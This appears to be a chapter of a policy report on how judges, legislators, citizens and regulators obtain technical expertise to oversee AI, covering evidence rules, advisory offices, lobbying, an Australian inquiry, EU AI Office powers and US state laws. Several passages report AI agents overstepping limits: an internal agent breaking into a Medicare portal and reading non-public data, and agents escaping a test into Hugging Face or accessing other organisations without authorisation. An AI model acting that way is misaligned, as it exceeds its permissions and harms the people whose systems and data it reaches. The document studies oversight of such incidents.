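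In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A party would also have to tell its opponent in advance that it intended to use AI-generated evidence.

The draft's explanatory note would give judges a useful list of things to check: whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, whether someone else could reproduce or audit the result, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether the opponent has had enough information about how it works. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached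 it, although an expert could overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate. The note also recommends telling jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. Like Wisconsin's warning about COMPAS scores, that instruction would not indicate how far to discount the output.

The narrower wording addresses the complaint about printouts, but it would probably exclude a system like Horizon, because the draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and Horizon recorded transactions and added them up. A rule based on what the evidence is supposed to prove would include both kinds of system, but it would be harder to keep from covering thermometers and phone records too.

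In May the committee decided to consult technical experts and litigators before sending the revised rule out for comment. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committees, took no action on it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. The experts who spoke to the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly towards shelving the project.

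Delaying a rule has some advantages, since a poor definition could burden courts for years. But until there is a rule, a defendant who faces an unexplained AI result needs a lawyer who thinks to raise Rule 702 and can persuade the judge that it should apply.

### The judges' manual

Federal judges can prepare for technical cases with the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center produces with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine. The fourth edition appeared on 31 December 2025 and is the first with a chapter on AI. Work on it began with a workshop in 2021, and the previous edition dates from 2011. In 2023 the center also published an introduction to AI for judges, by James Baker, Laurie Hobart and Matthew Mittelsteadt. It suggests questions judges can ask about matters such as a system's training data, error rates and possible bias.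 These questions should stay useful for longer than a description of current models would.

The new edition also had a chapter of more than 90 pages on climate science, which the center removed within six weeks. The chapter, by Jessica Wentz, a lawyer, and Radley Horton, a scientist, described methods for attributing weather events to climate change, a central issue in lawsuits against oil and gas companies. RealClimate's *The Climate Science reference they don’t want Judges to read* (2026) reports that the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee began sending critical letters on 16 January, and that 27 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the center on 29 January. ProPublica's *Under GOP Pressure, Federal Agency Pulls Climate Change Chapter From Official Manual* reports that on 6 February the center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, told West Virginia's attorney general that the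 center had omitted the chapter. The amended manual included no explanation for the omission.

Critics had a reasonable concern about the people involved. The chapter's authors had thanked Michael Burger, who also works with a law firm that represents claimants in climate cases. National Law Review's *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026) complains that neither the authors nor the publishers disclosed this, and that one peer reviewer had been an expert witness for claimants. It also argues that the chapter presented contested attribution methods as settled. RealClimate, a website on climate science, replies that the chapter was a clear, mainstream and properly reviewed summary. ProPublica notes that the chapter acknowledged uncertainty in some areas and generally reflected the UN climate panel's conclusions.

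An undisclosed interest is a good reason to add a disclosure and have other specialists check the chapter. Their review could have corrected the disputed passages on attribution and kept the basic account of how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Removing the whole chapter left judges unable to tell which statements, if any, were wrong.

The National Academies kept the climate chapter on their own website until August 2026. Mogensen's *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge’s manual* reports that after President Trump threatened their funding, they removed it too and announced a review of how it had been developed. The AI chapter stayed in the manual when the center removed the climate chapter, but it has the same publishers, and AI developers are also defendants in major lawsuits. Judges will be better able to decide how far to rely on the AI chapter if the publishers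 disclose the authors' and reviewers' interests and explain any later changes.

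## How legislatures and the public get technical advice

Legislators vote on many subjects each year. Unlike judges, who decide one case at a time on the evidence the parties bring, they can ask almost anyone for help, but they have little time to use the answers. Hearings are the most visible source of help, but legislators also rely on their own staff, research offices inside the legislature, scientists on fellowships, and lobbyists.

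Hearings are a poor way to learn a subject. In the US House of Representatives, a member normally has five minutes to question a witness, including the answers. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, recalls a senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg whether "emailing within WhatsApp" informed Facebook's advertisers, although WhatsApp does not carry email. Rusbridger also asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and an MP with a good adviser can ask good questions without having a doctorate.

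Legislators learn more when they put the same question to several companies. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told a committee of British MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The evidence showed that the companies used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. The MPs could see this without understanding the thresholds, but they would have needed technical advice to tell which were too low.

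Congress gets some of its technical advice from fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, usually for a year, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. A fellow can read a developer's safety report and draft questions for a hearing. When the fellow leaves, the office often has to rebuild that expertise.

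### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had a larger and more permanent source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes him and several colleagues who wanted Congress to have its own experts. They worried more about the President's agencies than about private companies. The OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies before it closed.

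A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from a committee chair, and the Technology Assessment Board decided whether OTA should take it on. The board had six senators and six representatives, always split equally between the parties. For each study, OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel of outside scientists and people from industry and campaign groups. Panel members criticised the plan and the drafts, but they did not have to agree or endorse the result. Other specialists then reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release. The staff normally set out several policy options with the likely effects of each, and left Congress to choose.

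This arrangement let the staff hear each side's objections before publishing, and they knew enough to judge whether those objections were sound. A committee that hears two rival witnesses in one afternoon has neither advantage. OTA could also contradict the government. In 1984, while the Reagan administration was seeking money to research missile defence in space, an OTA paper by the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to guide policy.

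The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had roughly 140 permanent staff in its last years and cost a little over $20 million a year. A full assessment often took one to two years, so it could arrive after the vote it was meant to inform. Critics also accused the office of bias and of serving only a narrow group in Congress. OTA had never fully settled whom it worked for. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities instead of waiting for committees to ask.

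After Republicans won both houses in 1994, their leaders wanted a smaller government and started with Congress itself. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was under threat, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Congress ended OTA's funding in 1995, and for a long time others mostly did not take over its work. Congress did not direct its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to build up technology assessment until the 2002 fiscal year, and GAO produced 16 assessments between then and 2019. The drop from OTA's 750 publications was large, although the totals are not directly comparable because OTA's included many shorter papers.

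The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) opened a science and technology office the same year with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140, which would make it about as large as OTA was. GAO can examine federal agencies' records, but its new office has no board of legislators, split equally between the parties, to choose its subjects.

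The UK Parliament has had its own science office, POST, since 1989. It has a few dozen staff at most and is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside specialists review. Doctoral students on three-month fellowships write many of them. In the European Parliament, a panel of members called STOA chooses technical subjects, and a small secretariat commissions most of the studies from universities and consultants. POST can brief members much faster than the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could, but a four-page briefing only has room to explain what an evaluation is, not to check one. Neither office has the staff to examine a frontier model, so both rely on what developers, AI institutes and academics have published about these models.

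### Lobbying as free help

Lobbyists have more time and money than any of these offices. Hall and Deardorff (2006) noted in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that interest groups spent over a billion dollars a year lobbying Congress, around fifty times OTA's old budget. Studies had found that lobbyists spent most of their time with legislators who already agreed with them. This puzzled Hall and Deardorff, because lobbyists who wanted to buy votes or change minds should have concentrated on undecided legislators.

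Hall and Deardorff explain lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator who wants to influence a bill has to draft amendments, find evidence and persuade colleagues. Staff time is scarce, and the legislator cares about several subjects, some more than others. A lobbyist who specialises in one of them can supply research, political intelligence and draft text. This help lets the legislator do more towards a goal they already shared with the lobbyist's client. Hall and Deardorff compare it to a matching grant, because a lobbyist's draft amendment achieves nothing unless a legislator works to introduce and defend it.

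Suppose two legislators each spend 20 hours of staff time on a bill about AI agents. One wants light rules and the other wants strict ones. Developers' lobbyists help the staff of the legislator who wants light rules do three hours' worth of work in each hour. That legislator gets 60 hours' worth of work done and the other gets 20, although neither has changed their mind or taken any money. The legislator with help may also move more staff time to the bill, because each hour spent on it now achieves more.

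An advisory office that serves every member also subsidizes legislators' work, but it does not choose whom to help. If its help is worth one extra hour for every hour that either legislator's staff spend, the first gets 80 hours' worth of work done instead of 60, and the second gets 40 instead of 20. The gap remains 40 hours, but the ratio falls from 3:1 to 2:1. Closing such an office therefore does the most damage to members whose views attract few well-funded lobbyists.

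The theory also explains why legislators welcome campaign groups and think tanks that have no money to give. These groups can supply information that busy legislative offices lack. On frontier AI, however, they often cannot see the logs and internal test results that would make their help as valuable as a developer's. The theory therefore predicts that legislators allied with developers will have better evidence and better-drafted amendments than legislators critical of them. It also predicts that a developer will give its critics excellent help on measures they both support, but very little on other measures.

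Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators already know their goals. Many legislators have no settled view on how to test an AI agent, so a developer's briefing may shape their goals as well as help achieve them. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but they consider the conditions for it relatively uncommon. A new and highly technical subject may meet those conditions.

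Public bodies can fund evidence from outside the industry. von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, describes how Canada's energy regulator pays individuals and non-industry groups to prepare evidence for its hearings. Two regulators in Peru publish a table of the comments they received, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each. A legislative committee could do both in an AI inquiry, and the table would let outsiders see how often it had adopted a developer's wording.

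### The Australian inquiry

In August 2026 Australia's parliament set up a committee of 12 members from several parties to examine AI. Two months later the committee had to question OpenAI about an incident that few of its members could have investigated themselves.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September the company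 emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.

At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also explained that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people.

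Committee members didn't need to understand AI agents to judge these answers. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The wish to gather facts might explain some of those 29 days, but not why the company chose a public inbox, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI had reported a more recent breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, so fast notice was possible, although by then the company was monitoring its training runs in real time. Kwon conceded both points, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email.

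Members could also compare one statement with another. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, a Portuguese news report on the hearing, lists credentials among the things the agent viewed. The newspaper may have made a mistake, or OpenAI may have learned more since September. A layperson can notice the conflict and ask about it, but settling it requires someone who can read the server's records.

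| Question | Evidence available | Could a layperson judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI report the breach promptly? | Dates of the internal record and the email | Yes |
| Did it tell the right people? | The address it used and Kwon's explanation | Yes |
| Did the agent read personal records? | OpenAI's review and the agency's server records | Only with help from the agency's security staff |
| Has OpenAI found all the breaches? | The size and cost of its search | No |
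| Will the new monitoring prevent another? | Kwon's description and one early alert | No |

OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, with AI models doing much of the reading, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. These figures show the scale of the search but not how often it recognises a breach in the data it covers. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. If the search catches 80% of such cases, the true number is probably about six, and if it catches half, about ten. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach, but the number of transcripts doesn't show how often that search would miss one.

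The committee could have asked for a test of the search. An outside engineer could have hidden 100 realistic breach records among the data and counted how many the search found. Any member could have understood a result of 60 out of 100, but the engineer would have had to know what a realistic breach looks like.

On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to give security agencies early access to new models. Members were recommending people who could answer the questions they had been unable to answer themselves. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, which matters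 because the government's response to the breach was also open to criticism. The emails later showed that OpenAI's warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

In November the government announced plans for mandatory standards and an AI safety regulator, under which the institute would carry out the independent assessments. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its own review of the breach but kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the people able to do the testing would come from.

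The committee's final report has 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes several, including more money for the institute, embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" and a standing parliamentary committee on AI. A standing committee would let members build up knowledge over years and check whether companies' earlier statements proved true. The committee also wanted to stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of what they must disclose about certain incidents. This would make honest reporting less risky for companies, but the government would then need a good chance of catching those that stay silent.

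### Journalists, researchers and employees

Most of the public learned about the Medicare breach from journalists. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email, so readers could check the company's wording. The emails and messages between officials came out only because Senator Fatima Payman requested them. The minister released them on 23 November, nearly seven weeks after the hearing. Journalists are good at finding documents and comparing dates. On technical questions, they usually have to find an independent expert, and they face the same difficulties in doing so as any other non-expert.

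Outside researchers can run their own tests on a model that is on sale. They could not have found this breach, because the agent was internal and no customer could use it. For events inside a company, the public depends on the company's disclosures or an employee who speaks out.

Employees of AI developers take a risk if they raise concerns. Former employees told a committee of British MPs that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties discourage staff from doing so. The committee listed weak whistleblower protection among ten gaps in UK safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

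Whistleblower laws often protect people who report lawbreaking. In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies objected that many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. The agent in the Medicare breach broke no current law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. An OpenAI employee who had warned Australia in August might therefore have had little protection under a statute that covers only lawbreaking.

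Britain's 1998 law is somewhat broader, since it also covers dangers to health, safety or the environment. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and California protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks from frontier models. Each law protects employees only if they can show that their concern fits its terms, which may be hard for someone who has seen one worrying test result.

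A whistleblower can close an information gap much more easily than an expertise gap. If an employee hands over a log entry that records a breach on 12 August, anyone can see that the company knew about it by then. If the employee claims that the company's tests are inadequate, the public has to decide whether to trust one insider over another, and the employee may be mistaken or have a grievance. Laws that let employees take such claims to an agency with its own engineers are therefore more useful than laws that protect them only when they talk to the press.

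### Citizens' panels

Opinion polls record what people think before they have heard much evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* cites an Australian survey from August 2026 in which 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. A citizens' panel instead gives a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen partly at random, several days to hear experts, question them and discuss the subject. Denmark's Board of Technology popularized a version of this from the late 1980s. Its panels of about 15 people chose the questions, examined the experts in public and wrote their own report.

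Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 on two British citizens' juries on AI, each with 18 members who met for five days. Jurors had to choose between more accurate systems and systems that could explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they mostly preferred accuracy. For screening job applicants and dealing with offenders, they put more weight on explanations. They gave sensible reasons, such as that a rejected applicant needs to know what to improve.

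There is also evidence that panels can inform people who do not serve on them. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have studied ballot measures for several days and written a page of findings for the official voters' guide. John Gastil and colleagues found that voters who read such a page answered factual questions about the measure more accurately than voters who had not. The panels could question neutral experts and advocates from both sides. This would be hard to arrange for a panel studying a developer's unpublished tests.

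These studies show that laypeople can learn a technical subject well enough to weigh its costs and benefits. They don't show that a panel would notice a false claim accepted by every expert it heard from, and the mock jurors who overlooked flaws in a psychological study give some reason to doubt that it would. The British jurors took the accuracy figures as given. A panel could give good advice on how many unauthorised actions by an AI agent are tolerable, or how soon a company should report a breach. Someone else would have to run the tests before the panel could judge whether an agent met the limit.

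## What regulators can demand and whether they can understand it

A regulator can have the legal power to make a developer open its records and permanent staff to read them, both of which citizens' panels and most legislators lack. The European Union has gone furthest in granting that legal power. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

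### The AI Office's powers

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. An official with no technical training can ask for the documents that the Act requires every developer to keep, but to ask for the log of a particular test, an official must know that the log should exist.

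If the documents are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. A regulator with this power could run the missing 27,000 tests of an AI agent instead of having to accept a developer's 3,000 clean ones. A regulation in force since 10 August governs how developers must grant access and how the Commission chooses the experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

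Article 90 lets a panel of up to 60 independent experts send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can then use its other powers but does not have to. The panel cannot question a developer directly, but it can ask the Commission to request information it needs. Its members may know far more about AI than the officials do, but they will often have seen no more of an unreleased model than any other outsider.

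When the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or recall it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for developers that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 lists both offences under the 3% maximum. A lower maximum would have given a developer with a serious problem to hide a reason to refuse access and pay the smaller fine.

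### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

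On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in the preceding months. OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission asked how many such incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

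The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that her staff had received incident reports but lacked the full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her explanation that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The power to demand documents is of limited use here, because a developer cannot hand over a record of a breach it has not noticed.

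Developers may also disagree with the office about what they have to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the office about its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal. The duty to report depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers results such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. A developer could argue that an agent that only broke in and read some files caused none of these. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents.

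By late November the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers urge the Commission to do more than ask questions, and to build the capacity to check what developers say about their computing and test results. Four months is a short time to judge by. Christoph points out that under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the Commission opened cases within months but fined nobody in the first year. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the AI Office is also building its own secure test environments. The office could hardly examine a dangerous model safely without them.

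### Who reads the answers

Virkkunen told the European Parliament before enforcement began that the office had more than 140 staff. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández says that more than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico's, puts the unit at 37 officials. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate by the researcher Théophile Touzet that about 35 people work on the most powerful models. It suggests that the job will probably need more than 150 people, and that the EU's rigid pay scales slow recruitment because AI companies pay far more.

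The safety unit in the European Commission's AI Office had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who has led it since, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but no experience in AI safety. His inexperience matters less than a shortage of specialists. Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the office still had no lead scientific adviser. It has since filled that post.

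Forty people can read the replies from 30 companies, but they would struggle to test the claims in them. In the earlier example, checking the logs of the 27,000 extra agent tests took 4,500 hours. If 37 officials each work 1,700 hours a year, one such check would use about 7% of the unit's time, even if every official could do the checking. Ten checks would use more than 70%, leaving little for incident reports, legal work or dangers nobody has yet thought to test for.

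The office therefore has to buy testing from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided among subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI was spending roughly that much every three weeks on its search for further breaches by its agents. The office's own staff still have to decide what to test, notice if a contractor has tested the wrong thing and defend the result against the developer's engineers, possibly in court.

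### What American states receive

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of the three states has powers like the AI Office's. Two other California bills concern the people who would do the checking.

| Measure | What reaches the state | Who can read it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | The state's emergency office | No compulsory outside check |
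| New York RAISE Act | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No compulsory outside check |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosures about catastrophic risk, with a published safety framework | The state; anyone can read the framework | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | Reports from private certifying bodies | The Attorney General | The certifying bodies |
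| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Auditors' details and complaints about them | A state administrative agency | Auditors on the state's list |

Under SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for its work on earthquakes and wildfires. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to choose their safety practices and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

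California has so far made better provision for trusting developers than for verifying what they report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the state gets summaries of risk without the test data behind them, and that SB 53 has no mechanism for independent verification. An official who reads "we consider the risk low" cannot tell whether the developer ran 30 tests or 30,000. The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The emergency office has begun to acquire some expertise, and one of the report's writers now works there.

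The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives a cautious developer a reason to promise "appropriate testing" rather than 30,000 tests. The penalty is also too small to deter a false report worth many millions, even if the state catches every one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A developer could therefore write a weak framework and follow it without breaking any rule.

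The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, asks for much the same information as SB 53. It requires faster incident reports, which should help officials who can act on them, but three days after a breach a developer may not yet know what its agent did. New York's financial regulator has long examined banks, but it will have to find people who can examine AI developers. Its register will at least tell it which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper note that California has no such register, while New York's act lacks California's whistleblower protection.

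Of the three, only Illinois requires outside audits. How much they add will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor might confirm that a company followed its framework without assessing whether the framework was any good. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues instead for what it calls a crash test of the product, with public officials and outside experts setting the acceptable level of risk.

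Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, try to make outside checks on AI developers trustworthy without making the state an expert in AI. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. Enrolment makes auditors easier to trace and punish, but it does not show that they can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. The Attorney General would have the same difficulty judging certifying bodies under SB 813, and a bad choice could also leave injured people without compensation.

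### Models that never leave the company

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so no customer could complain about it and no outside researcher could test it. Internal models may also be more dangerous than those on sale. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

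The laws cover models used inside the company unevenly. Kwon and Casper think the EU Act probably applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems built solely for scientific research. But a developer must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. Before that, the office mostly has the developer's general safety framework. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal use explicitly, but Kwon and Casper found that neither defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duty begins. A federal bill from 2025 would have let officials demand code, data and the model's weights, but they could have enforced its rules only on systems released outside the company.

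Infrequent reporting widens the gap. A company can retrain an internal model or give it new permissions without announcing a new version. If it changes a model every week, the model will go through 13 versions between quarterly summaries, and an agent that could only read files at the start of the quarter may be able to start training runs by the end. The laws largely let developers decide which of these changes are important enough to report.

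Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. A regulator that has never heard of a model cannot conclude anything from silence about it, whereas a buyer who knows that a result exists can treat silence as bad news. The regulator could instead make a standing request that every developer list each model that can run code or start training without a person's approval, with the date it began work and any change to its permissions. Answering would take expertise, but an official with little of it could spot a model that appeared in an incident report but not on the list.

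*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a register of frontier models that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large each model is, what data and computing went into it, how they tested it and what they know of its risks. They would face penalties for fraud or omissions but would not have to meet any safety standard. The register's staff would learn the field by comparing every developer's disclosures.

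Hadfield would enforce registration mainly by penalising businesses that buy an unregistered model. That would work well against a foreign company that wants to sell in the country, but a model used only inside the company that built it has no buyer to penalise. A regulator would need other evidence to find such a model. A data centre's records of a very large training run would show that a model probably exists, and an employee could report an unregistered one. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Inspectors based inside the company could also check for themselves, with live access to monitoring data, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at power plants.

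### Where the experts could work

Governments that want more expertise can build a specialist agency, let the industry run a regulator under public supervision, or license private firms to do the regulating. Americans have tried all three in other industries, and Europeans have long used the third.

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for a federal process that decides whether a frontier model is safe to release. A public agency can compel developers to answer its questions, is accountable to voters and doesn't depend on any one developer's approval. It can also become good at its job if it has money. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and by 2001 the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months to about 14. But the fees came with deadlines, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues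 found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI agency could also miss safety problems if it were under pressure to clear a model before a rival's launch.

A specialised agency can also lack the right specialists. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008, while he was running an investment fraud. Its inspector general found that the agency had assigned inexperienced staff, who caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations and never checked his supposed trades with an independent party. Those staff had the power to demand the records that would have exposed him. An AI agency with junior staff could likewise obtain good documents from a developer and then accept the developer's explanation of them without checking it.

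Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive has called for a dedicated oversight body for frontier AI. It could resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA and pay its fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. Developers would have to belong to a similar body for AI to stay in the market. It could pay engineers more than the civil service does and change its technical rules faster than a legislature can.

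Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford, which turned out to be part of a fraud of about $7 billion. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that staff had not pursued the warnings properly, partly because they thought the certificates might fall outside their jurisdiction. A similar body for AI could make the same mistake with internal models if its rules covered only products. It could also depend more heavily on each member for funding. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can leave it short of money, but a body with five frontier developers as members might get a fifth of its budget from each.

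Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because there are few operators and the technology is dangerous. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include engineers from other plants to inspect each member. Joseph Rees, who studied it in the 1990s, thought it worked because every utility knew that one company's accident could close them all. But for years the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. The plant closed in 1987 only after the federal regulator learned that operators slept on duty and ordered it to shut down. AI developers also have reason to fear each other's accidents, but they compete far more fiercely than utilities with regional monopolies did, and may be less willing to let a rival's engineers inspect them.

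Hadfield favours a market in regulation. The government would set required results, such as a limit on unauthorised actions, and license private regulators. Each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those results, and could pay whatever it took to hire engineers. A government that licensed four regulators would have to judge those four organisations instead of every model.

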